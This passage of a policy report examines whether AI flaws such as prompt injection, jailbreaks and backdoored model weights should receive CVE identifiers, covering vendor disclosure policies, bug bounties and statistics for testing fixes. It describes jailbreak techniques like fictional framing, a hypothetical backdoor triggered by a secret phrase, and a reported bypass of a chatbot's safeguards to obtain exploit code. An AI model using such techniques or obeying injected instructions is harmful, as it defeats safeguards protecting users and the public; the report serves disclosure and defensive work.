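He still recommends putting the main defences in the application. He compares a language model to a deputy who has more authority than the people giving it messages and is easily confused about whose orders to follow. The remedy is to limit the model's authority with ordinary code. When the model reads text from an outsider, the system can restrict it to what that outsider would be allowed to do. An email assistant reading a stranger's message then couldn't forward the user's invoices, whatever the message contained. NVIDIA's comparison is wrong about the cause of prompt injection, but its practical conclusion holds for attacks that make an application take an action.

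An application can do much less to contain a jailbreak, because the harm is in the text and a chatbot has to return text. The application's maker can add a second filter, but that will be imperfect too. NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or limit hostile queries, which amounts to blaming its maker for lacking a complete defence that nobody knows how to build.

The comparison works best for attempts to copy a hosted model, because these may need many queries, as blind SQL injection does. The company running the service can limit queries and hide the raw scores. If the weights are available for download, however, an attacker can run the model privately, without access controls or monitoring. Lai and Spring suggested restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, since attackers may be able to extract one from the other, but a developer can't restrict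 access to weights that are already public.

Where the vulnerability lies affects which product the CVE ID names, because the CVE Program's rules on shared functions depend on whether an application could have used the function securely. Applications can prevent SQL injection and many prompt injections by using the database or model securely, so each application that fails to do so gets its own ID. A jailbreak that no application can reliably block would get a single ID, if it counted as a vulnerability at all, and the model would be the natural product to name.

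### One model in thousands of applications

For ordinary libraries, the CVE Program has a workable way to identify the supplier. Apache assigned the ID for the Log4j flaw, and companies whose products contained the library cited that ID in their own advisories. Under the program's rules, updating a component to remove a known flaw does not count as a new vulnerability in the product.

This is harder to apply to downloadable models. The person who uploaded a model may have no security contact, and other people may have retrained it several times since. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established ways of disclosing vulnerabilities, lists ownership of AI vulnerabilities among the problems that need more research.

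The number of applications can be large. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. A search of public GitHub code for the models' names found 3,757 of them, about 22%, in 5,040 repositories. The study also found 419 models that other people had made by retraining flagged ones, and 1,239 online applications that referred to flagged models.

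One small model for classifying sentiment appeared in 449 repositories and 82 of the online applications. Other developers had retrained it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. A warning on the original model's page might not reach the users of any of these.

The scanner looks for unsafe operations, malicious changes to the model's structure, and code that runs when a program loads the model, so its findings are weak evidence about backdoors learned from poisoned data. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing, and a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. But the search covered only public code, so it missed models used in private products.

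The study offers some support to both sides. More than 13,000 of the flagged models didn't appear in any of the public repositories, so giving each one an identifier would create many records that few people need. As NVIDIA argues, a safer framework or file format would also deal with many of the loading problems at once. But when many products use a bad model, their makers may have only the model's name to search for.

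### A backdoored model in three products

The argument is easier to judge with one flaw and a few products. Take the popular coding model whose weights an attacker replaced, so that a secret phrase makes it write insecure code. Suppose the bad file stays online for a week in March and three companies download it:

- One includes it unchanged in a code editor.
- One trains it further on its own code and uses the result in a hosted code-writing service.
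- One uses it in a help-desk tool that summarises customers' messages for staff to read.

This case passes both of NVIDIA's tests because the model violates the integrity of the code it writes and the problem is specific to one file. A CNA could give one ID to the model or a separate ID to each product.

| Who needs to know | One ID for the model | Three IDs for the products |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloaded the weights directly | Can match the model and date | Finds no record of the model |
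| A customer of the code editor | Needs the editor's maker to say that it contains the model | Can look up the editor and its version |
| A customer of the code-writing service | Needs its maker to test the retrained model | Gets a warning if its maker investigates |
| A customer of the help-desk tool | May get a false alarm | Gets an alarm for a product that may be safe |
| The maker of a fourth product that nobody has examined | Can check for the bad file | Has no reason to look |

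Under the rules, the model and the editor should probably share one ID, because both contain the same file. A CNA that doesn't consider weights to be code could still assign a single ID on the grounds that there is no secure way to use a coding model with an unknown trigger phrase.

The other two products are less certain to qualify for IDs. Further training might have removed the backdoor from the code-writing service's model. The CVE Record could list that product's status as "unknown" until someone tested it, although the rules favour a separate ID when the CNA is unsure. The help-desk tool writes summaries, so a backdoor that affects only code probably has no security impact there. A plan for three product IDs might therefore result in only one or two.

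One ID for the model seems better, because the same repair, replacing the weights, applies everywhere, and three unconnected records would hide the common cause. The record could also list the editor as an affected product, so that its customers could find the record by the editor's name.

The editor should get a separate ID only if it has its own flaw. For example, if it ran the model's code without the programmer's approval, replacing the model's weights would not fix that.

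A single ID does depend on the makers knowing which model they used and telling their customers, and the tools for this are incomplete. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a bill of materials for AI systems, examined SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing software components. Both can link a component to a CVE ID, but neither connects the ID to the way a model was trained or to the other models that depend on it. Model cards, which developers write to describe their models, contain no CVE information. A customer's scanner could therefore miss the bad model inside the editor even if the CVE Record were perfect.

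NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE ID, but says checks on the origin and authenticity of data and files are often a better answer. In this example, a digital signature from the developer would have exposed the swap if the three companies had checked it. It would not have helped if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data and then signed the result. Signatures also provide no way to warn people who already have a bad file to delete it, which is the purpose of an identifier and a public record.

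Few developers seem to make such checks. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how 817 repositories used flagged models and found no sign in any of the recurring patterns that the code verified a model's origin. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) asks for more than NVIDIA's exception. It says that CVE has historically covered vulnerabilities and not malicious components, so backdoored models and poisoned datasets fall outside it and create blind spots. It wants the CVE Program to incorporate new standards for AI, on the grounds that organisations already use CVE and would adopt them faster. But the rules already let a CNA assign an ID to a product that someone has modified to be malicious, as the Trivy record shows, and the company gives no example of a CNA refusing an ID for a backdoored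 model. A poisoned dataset is a stronger example of a gap, because the CNA would first have to accept that the dataset was a product.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of these disputes are about testable facts. An engineer can test whether an application can block an attack without changes to the model. Researchers can test whether further training removed a particular backdoor, and a company can check whether its inventory lists the models in its products. The answers will differ between flaws, which is a good reason for a CNA to decide case by case.

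Other disputes are about what CVE is for. NVIDIA wants IDs only where they "drive real remediation", and regards an ID for a problem that nobody can fix as noise. The CVE Program's rules, however, favour assigning an ID even when the case is doubtful or no fix exists, so that people can identify and discuss the problem. Spring and his colleagues likewise thought that IDs might prompt machine-learning researchers and security teams to talk to each other, even before anyone knew how to fix the flaws.

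NVIDIA's narrower view has a practical basis, because a CVE ID can now oblige an organisation to fix a flaw. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* explained in 2020 that, in the US federal government, "known" usually meant that the flaw was in the NVD, and so had a CVE ID. If every chatbot had an open ID for jailbreaks, a security team might have to keep renewing an exception or switch the chatbot off. This was one reason many CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat the flaw in gradient descent as a weakness.

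Whether bypassing a model's refusals counts as a vulnerability also depends on whom CVE should protect. People who think it should protect only a product's owners and users will see little reason to assign a CVE ID to a jailbreak that produces instructions for making poison, while those who think it should also protect potential poisoning victims will see more reason. The two groups could disagree about the ID even if they agreed on how the jailbreak works and how often it succeeds.

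## Can a jailbreak be counted, reproduced and marked as fixed?

Researchers can count and reproduce jailbreaks if they agree on a unit and report their results as success rates. It is much harder to say when a developer has fixed one. An update may lower a jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero, and people who use a hosted chatbot usually can't tell which version they are using. These problems would remain even if every CNA agreed that jailbreaks were vulnerabilities. Ordinary software bugs can pose similar problems, but few pose all of them.

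### Prompt, technique or underlying failure

One user gets poison instructions from a chatbot by asking for them as dialogue in a play. Another asks for the same instructions as a scene in a radio drama, and a third asks about a different poison in a short story. These could be three flaws, because the prompts differ, or one, because they all use fiction. They could also be symptoms of a larger flaw, that the model's refusals depend too much on how people word their requests.

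Giving each jailbreak prompt its own ID would produce an almost unlimited number of IDs, since anyone can reword a request. A prompt is also closer to an exploit than to a vulnerability. Counting underlying failures instead would make the categories too broad, because every chatbot's refusals probably depend partly on wording. That makes the failure a general type of weakness, which is what CWE entries are for.

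A technique is somewhere in between, and several organisations already count jailbreaks this way. The CERT Coordination Center gave the two techniques in its 2025 note separate sub-numbers, VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, lists jailbreaks by tactic, and a single entry can cover several models. Anthropic has drafted a scheme that grades jailbreaks partly by how many different tasks the same technique works on, which would make little sense if every prompt were a separate jailbreak.

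It can still be unclear whether asking for a play and asking for a radio drama are the same technique. The CVE Program's test is whether a supplier could fix the two independently, which a developer can try by retraining the model to resist requests for plays. If requests for radio dramas stop working too, they probably belong under the same ID. If requests for short stories still work, they may be a separate vulnerability, or the fix may be incomplete.

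The code-security company Semgrep considers the test too vague for practical use. Its *The CVE program’s new rules* gives the example of a flaw in a protocol that many products use. Updating the protocol might fix all of those products, but that may be unrealistic. The test is therefore difficult to apply outside AI as well.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA can correct its count later by splitting one ID into several or merging several into one. Advisories and scanners that used the old ID then have to be updated. If a jailbreak works only when two conditions occur together, such as a fictional setting and a particular language, the CNA should count one vulnerability. Assigning one ID to each technique, for each model or service that can be fixed separately, seems most workable. The developer could keep the test prompts private to avoid spreading working attacks.

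### One technique, eight vendors

Under the CVE rules, a jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots would probably get eight IDs, although two chatbots that run the same model might share one.

The main argument for a single ID is that jailbreaks often transfer: a prompt developed against one model also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which prompts transferred from openly available models to closed ones. It also shows a prompt developed against a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) getting an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which has 125 million. That example is weak evidence of transfer because OPT-125m is a base model with no refusal training.

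*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer to a second model if it was strong against the first and if the two models represented text similarly internally. Transfer also increased when the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in these internal representations, in addition to gaps in safety training. If they are right, when eight chatbots fail to the same technique, the failures may well share a cause.

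A shared cause isn't enough for a single CVE ID, though. The closest precedent is a protocol flaw, which gets one ID if there is no secure way to use the protocol. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* gives the Bluetooth flaw CVE-2019-9506 as an example, and points out that assigning the ID to the protocol makes clear that its designers are responsible for the fix. But nobody is responsible for the similarity between eight companies' models, so each company has to repair its own, and some may finish months after others or never try.

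Jailbreaks also transfer to different degrees. A technique might succeed 60% of the time on one chatbot and 5% on another, and a customer of the second would learn little from a record about both. Eight separate records could each have their own test results and repair dates, and a CERT/CC note could link them, as such notes sometimes do for ordinary CVE IDs. Separate records require more paperwork, but they match the work that the companies have to do.

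### What a report needs

A jailbreak prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A screenshot of one success shows that the prompt can work, but not how often.

Cattell and colleagues argue that reports about models have to meet some threshold of statistical validity, and that the threshold varies with the problem. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, while other errors matter only in large numbers. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, the developer may want to act after a single success. For most jailbreaks, a CNA would need more:

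- the number of trials and the number of successes
- the model, the date, the language and the settings, including how much randomness the tester allowed
- the success rate for the same requests without the jailbreak
- a rule, written before the test, for deciding what counts as a success.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) shows why it matters which language is tested and what the result is compared with. On one standard set of harmful requests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 8% of requests made without a jailbreak, depending on the language. With one jailbreak technique, the rate was 44% in Spanish, 61% in English and 65% in Arabic. A report that gave only the English figure would be accurate but would not describe how the model behaved in other languages.

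The answer format can also affect whether a model refuses. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, tested models with answers in JSON, a structured data format, and with free-form answers, where refusals largely disappeared. Someone who repeated an experiment with the same prompts but a different answer format might wrongly conclude that the developer had changed the model.

People can also disagree about whether a result counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. More trials can't settle such a dispute if the two sides have different standards for success. In the poison example, whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether instructions count if they leave out a necessary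 ingredient.

### An invented test of a fix

Suppose a researcher tests the play technique on a hosted chatbot 50 times and gets usable instructions in 12 of them, a success rate of 24%. After the developer announces an update, the researcher runs another 50 trials with the same settings and judging rule and gets 5 successes. The success rate is now 10%, less than half what it was before.

A two-proportion test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap of this size if the update had changed nothing. It starts by combining both rounds, which gives 17 successes in 100 trials, or 17%. The test then divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would normally vary by chance:

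z = (0.24 − 0.10) / √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.86

A z of 1.86 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. If the update had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 6% of such experiments. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so this result doesn't establish that the update worked.

The result doesn't show that the update failed, either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a very slight rise to a fall of about 28 percentage points. Because the numbers are small, the result is also sensitive to how borderline answers are judged. If the researcher had counted one more of them as a success before the update, making 13, the p-value would have been about 0.04. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.11 for the original figures.

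A larger sample with the same success rates would be much more convincing.

| Trials in each round | Successes before | Successes after | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 5 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 24 | 10 | 2.64 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 48 | 20 | 3.73 | 0.0002 |

The rates might change with more data. If the true rates were 24% and 10%, a test with about 110 trials in each round would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher should choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the p-value drops below 5% will sometimes find an improvement that isn't there.

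The trials also need to be independent and relevant to the claim. Repeating one prompt fifty times measures how well that prompt works. To measure the technique, the researcher needs many different wordings and requests, and should test the updated model on a separate set in case the developer trained it on the reported prompts.

A developer can clearly reduce a jailbreak's success rate without fixing the flaw. At a 24% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. At 10%, the chance is still 65%. Having to retry is a significant inconvenience only if each attempt is expensive or the developer bans people who keep trying.

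Even if the researcher got no successes in 50 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 trials without a success. A developer can easily automate that many trials, but an outsider who sends hundreds of requests for poison instructions may lose their account.

Random behaviour alone is a weak reason to refuse a CVE ID. Some ordinary software bugs, called race conditions, can be exploited only when two operations happen in a particular order, so an attack may need many attempts. But an engineer can usually find the faulty code and show that a patch removes it, even if the attack rarely works. With a jailbreak, the success rate may be the only evidence that the flaw exists or has been fixed.

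### Which version is affected?

A customer of a hosted model may have no installed version to compare with a CVE Record. Cattell and colleagues note that users often can't see a model's version and can't reproduce a problem after the developer fixes it. If the developer then disputes the original report, a CNA may have to rely on saved outputs or on tests that only the developer can run.

Fable 5, for example, kept its name when its safeguards changed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the service. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and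 brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

A CVE Record that listed "Claude Fable 5" as affected would be correct for June but possibly misleading for July. The record could use dates instead, as the rules allow. The suspension would make this unusually easy, because the public couldn't use Fable 5 between the old safeguards and the new ones. If a developer changed safeguards without suspending access, customers would have to rely on the developer to say when the change happened and whether everyone received it on the same day.

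Naming the underlying model would not help much. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same one, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic released it only to selected partners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 defeats a particular combination of trained model and classifiers. Anthropic says the classifiers might change over time, so even a permanent version number for the model would not fully identify what the attacker defeated.

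Some developers let programmers choose a dated copy of a hosted model, which makes tests easier to repeat. A developer could also keep old versions, including their filters, available to an independent tester. Both measures would make disputes less dependent on the company's word, though ordinary customers still couldn't check the chatbot on a website.

Versions are much clearer for downloadable weights. A record can identify the exact file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Another researcher can then run the same tests years later if the report also gives the software and settings.

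But a new release does not remove the old model file, which matters more for jailbreaks than for most software bugs. A company that updates Log4j protects itself from other people's attacks. With a downloadable model, the person who wants poison instructions may also choose which version to run, and has no reason to update. A CVE ID could still help a company that runs a public chatbot on the old weights, since the company could switch to a better version, but it would do little to stop someone who runs the old model at home.

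### Repairs that stop one wording

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes an attack harder or less harmful. By this definition, a filter in front of a chatbot and a new line in the system prompt are both mitigations. Retraining is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but the model may have no identifiable vulnerable part that the developer can remove.

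Each of these fixes can block the reported prompt without blocking the technique behind it. A filter might block requests that mention a play but allow ones that mention a radio drama. A new instruction not to give dangerous information in fiction might not help when the user writes in another language. Retraining could block both variations and still miss wordings unlike the examples in the training data.

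There is less public evidence on whether jailbreaks survive updates than on whether they transfer, partly because outsiders can rarely go back to an old version to compare. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

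This is good evidence that a developer can quickly suppress a known technique, but weaker evidence about related techniques, because the 99% applies only to the reported one and the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a developer could improve its jailbreak score by making the product less useful. A report on a fix should therefore include the rates of both wrongly blocked requests and successful attacks.

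Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It compares this with software, which always has vulnerabilities too, but says those are generally easier to find and patch.

A developer that fixes a jailbreak only in English can't assume it has also fixed it in Hindi or Bengali, which is another reason to test beyond the original report. *IndicJR* found that both types of attack it transferred between languages worked in every South Asian language it tested, although success rates varied considerably between models. Downloadable models had very high rates in most languages, while hosted models were safer but often still failed more than half the time.

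When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let the CNA keep the existing ID or assign a new one. Apache assigned a new ID, CVE-2021-45046, when its first fix for Log4Shell proved incomplete in some configurations.

If a jailbreak got a new ID after every partial fix, one technique could end up with a long series of records. It would be better to keep the original ID while the technique still works and update the record with new test results. In the invented example, the chatbot would remain "affected" after the update, because it still gave forbidden instructions in 5 of 50 trials. CVE Records can mark a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, but they have no status for an attack that now works less often. The success rate would have to go in the description or in a linked report, where most scanners wouldn't use it.

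A CNA could call the technique fixed once its success rate fell below a stated limit in a test with new wordings and several languages. Any limit would be partly arbitrary, and a limit of 1% might be reasonable for a jailbreak that elicits insults but much too high for one that elicits help with weapons. The developer should also repeat the test after later updates, as Cattell and colleagues recommend, because a flaw that disappears from one version can return in another.

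### Would the IDs add too much noise?

StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, thinks CVE-style identifiers would make matters worse. Its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called CISA's 2023 proposal to use them for AI models "a pretty bad recommendation". StackAware argued that CVE IDs already create a lot of noise and that AI systems don't give the same result every time. NVIDIA has a similar complaint about noise.

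The amount of noise depends heavily on what gets its own ID. Suppose researchers found 20 new jailbreak techniques in a year and each worked on eight companies' chatbots. A separate ID for each technique at each company would add 160 records, or about 0.3% of the roughly 48,000 that the CVE List gained in 2025, as implied by figures from Trend Micro and Black Kite. If CNAs instead gave separate IDs to 50 wordings of each technique for each company, there would be 8,000 new records, and StackAware's complaint would be hard to answer.

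Even a few records can be a nuisance if security teams have to keep renewing exceptions for flaws they can't fix. The tag for hosted services would let organisations handle some of these records separately. A jailbreak record would be more useful if it recommended a precaution, such as not relying on the model's refusals to keep dangerous instructions from the public.

Supporters of assigning CVE IDs more broadly can point out that the CVE Program has handled difficult cases before. Its older *CVE Counting Rules* allowed IDs for flaws in protocols, standards and file formats, where one flaw might appear in many companies' products. The Program eventually accepted cloud services too, and its AI working group hoped to build on that work for models that change daily.

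These precedents address the objections about shared flaws and missing version numbers better than the objection about unclear repairs. A cloud provider can usually find the bug on its servers and confirm that it is gone. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have observed that machine-learning vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely than software vulnerabilities, even when they are easy to exploit. A CNA could reduce the noise by numbering only techniques that work repeatedly in a documented test and by publishing their success rate after each repair. It would still have to explain to customers why a product with the latest update remained on the list.

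## What do AI developers number, and what do they handle elsewhere?

AI developers assign CVE IDs to bugs in their software, but they mostly handle jailbreaks as a safety matter, through separate email addresses, forms and private bounties. OpenAI makes this distinction in its CVE policy, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) make a similar one in their rules for security reports. A CNA normally gets the first chance to assign CVE IDs to flaws in its own products, so these rules settle many cases before anyone else reviews them.

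### OpenAI's CVE policy

In November 2025, OpenAI published a policy on when it assigns CVE IDs (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" such as jailbreaks, hallucinations (invented facts) and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

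OpenAI gives no reason for this exclusion in the policy, and it is easier to defend for invented facts than for policy bypasses. A chatbot that invents a court case has given a poor response, and the CVE Program's AI working group had already concluded that poor responses don't get IDs. But OpenAI does not distinguish between a policy bypass that produces an explicit story and one that reveals another customer's conversation. If a researcher called the leak a jailbreak, OpenAI might treat it as a safety report.

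Prompt injection does not appear in the policy. If a coding tool from OpenAI, running on a programmer's computer, followed a hidden instruction and ran an attacker's command, the flaw would probably qualify for a CVE ID, because OpenAI distributes the tool and the attacker gains some control. A flaw that made an assistant on OpenAI's servers leak a user's mail probably would not qualify, because OpenAI "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues".

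Microsoft does assign CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted services, including EchoLeak, the prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2026, it also assigned CVE-2026-69836 to a flaw in Entra ID, its sign-in service, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to the security company Veracode, Microsoft had dealt with that flaw entirely on its own servers. However, the Copilot records all concern stolen data or unwanted commands, so they offer little evidence of how Microsoft would treat a jailbreak that only produced forbidden text.

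Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, treats hosted services much as OpenAI does. Its *Vulnerability transparency* (2025) describes issuing CVE IDs for flaws in open-source software and in closed-source products that it distributes. The CVE rules recommend, but don't require, an ID for a hosted flaw that could cause significant harm. OpenAI's rule has a larger effect because so many people use its models only through its servers.

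A written exclusion can also help a researcher. The CVE rules let a supplier decline a whole type of flaw in advance, so once a jailbreak is public, nobody has to wait 72 hours for OpenAI's answer. Another CNA with suitable scope, usually a CNA of last resort, can then decide instead. A company with no written policy can cause more delay.

### Anthropic's scope

*Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), a trade-press article that cites the CVE Program, reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. According to the article, the designation covers vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. The date is plausible because Infosecurity Magazine reported that an official at the European Union's cybersecurity agency still described Anthropic as a potential CNA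 in April.

This scope includes hosted services. It doesn't mention models, so whether it covers them depends largely on whether a model counts as software, a point on which NVIDIA and the CISA officials differ. The scope also authorizes Anthropic to number a flaw without obliging it to number any particular one.

The scope in the article would not cover the bugs that Anthropic's models find in other people's software, although Callahan presents the designation as a response to the huge number of them. If Claude finds an error in the FreeBSD operating system, for example, Anthropic can't number it as a flaw in its own product. To number it, Anthropic would need a different role, such as the one in the CVE Program's pilot for AI companies that find other suppliers' bugs.

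On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic counted 733 CVE and GitHub advisories by 2 November 2026 for vulnerabilities it had reported to others. These advisories reflect Claude's ability to find bugs and don't show how Anthropic treats flaws in Claude. A better example is CVE-2026-22561, which GCVE lists for the Claude for Windows installer. It is an ordinary software bug in which the installer could search for files in a location that an attacker might control.

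Anthropic's rules for security reports exclude jailbreaks too. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in its websites, applications and other internet-facing systems. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and directs jailbreak reports to a separate safety address. The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays for flaws in infrastructure and code, also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

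Both documents determine who reads a report and whether Anthropic pays for it, but neither mentions CVE IDs, and both predate the reported designation. Anthropic could still assign an ID to a jailbreak, but this seems unlikely if the report never reaches the people who assign them.

The bounty rules are more informative about AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally asks the user before running a command. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass this prompt, and in May it was working on a broader fix for them. Users can also let Claude Code edit files without asking. If another program then runs one of the edited files, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability.

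This puts the security boundary in the application. A prompt injection that got a command past the permission prompt would presumably be a security flaw, but one that only led Claude to suggest a bad command might not be. NVIDIA would approve of this, since Anthropic can fix the permission prompt without changing the model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| CNA scope | Its own products and services | Software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes |
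| Prompt injection | Not mentioned; could qualify if it compromises data or distributed software | Not mentioned by name; the bug bounty accepts ways around Claude Code's permission prompt |
| Jailbreaks | Outside the CVE policy | Outside the security policy and the public bug bounty |
| Hosted services | Generally no CVE ID | Within the reported CNA scope |
| Where jailbreak reports go | Safety channels, including a private bounty | A safety address, a public form, a private bounty and an open programme for cyber jailbreaks |

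### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Computer Weekly's *Amid uncertainty, Armis becomes newest CVE numbering authority* lists Google and Meta among the CNAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that neither company accepts jailbreaks as security reports. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI limit their disclosure programmes to more traditional problems, such as stolen company data or access to other users' accounts.

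Google's stated reason is that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a bad answer and have no place to explain the technique that produced it, which a developer would need to block other uses of the same jailbreak.

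The two researchers also dispute that repairs take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5 partly supports them, since the company trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. But that classifier targeted one reported technique and blocked harmless requests more often. Google could reasonably reply that it meant making models resist jailbreaks in general.

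SpaceXAI asks people to email model issues to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, and Barton-Cooper can't tell whether the company acted on his.

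### What a private channel provides

A jailbreak bounty can provide payment and model access, which a CVE ID doesn't. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of requests. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers and test it on a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic sets the payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The payment gives skilled people a reason to look for the worst failures and tell the developer first.

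In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and they took part. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's bounty has similar terms, and quote its rule that the NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

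Suppose a researcher in such a programme finds a technique that works on eight companies' chatbots. The first company pays for the finding and trains a classifier to block the technique. The other seven may never find out, because it is unclear whether the NDA allows the researcher to warn them. The companies' customers have no public record to look up. If another researcher rediscovers the technique a year later, nobody outside the first company can tell that it is the same one or that an earlier fix has stopped working.

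Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share information about model flaws with each other privately. The public can't see how much they use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish this.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software bugs. When a software company discloses a bug it has fixed, customers learn they need to install an update. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, and a published technique might still work on another company's model or on old weights that anyone can download. But this mainly justifies withholding the prompt. CERT/CC's note on the two systemic jailbreaks described the techniques and affected services without a working prompt, and a developer could publish a similar notice after a repair.

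Anthropic follows a different rule for bugs it finds in other companies' software. From January 2027, it will give suppliers 30 days to fix serious flaws before making them public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Suppliers can therefore expect publication even if they have not finished a fix. The deadline does not generally apply to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic, and participants in the jailbreak bounty may have to stay silent about a flaw indefinitely, even after it is repaired.

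Anthropic also has channels without these terms. Anyone can use its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) page to submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. That is too strong for biological threats at Anthropic, but they may still be right that such a researcher can't count on getting a reply or being allowed to publish later.

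In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It requires no NDA and pays nothing. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same technique to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure, since the US government's export controls had just forced it to suspend the model. Another possible explanation is that security researchers expect to publish, while few biologists would want a public list of ways to get help with a pathogen. Either way, the programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports on much the same terms as reports of ordinary bugs.

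A researcher may also lose legal protection when a company excludes jailbreaks from its security policy. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but that policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of models. Trying to obtain harmful answers may also break a developer's terms of use. A company could protect these researchers by extending its legal promise to jailbreak research, without assigning CVE IDs to jailbreaks.

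### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The suspension of Fable 5 also exposed a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. The government treated the bypass as grounds for export controls, while Anthropic considered it a borderline case involving routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models, many weaker ones found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

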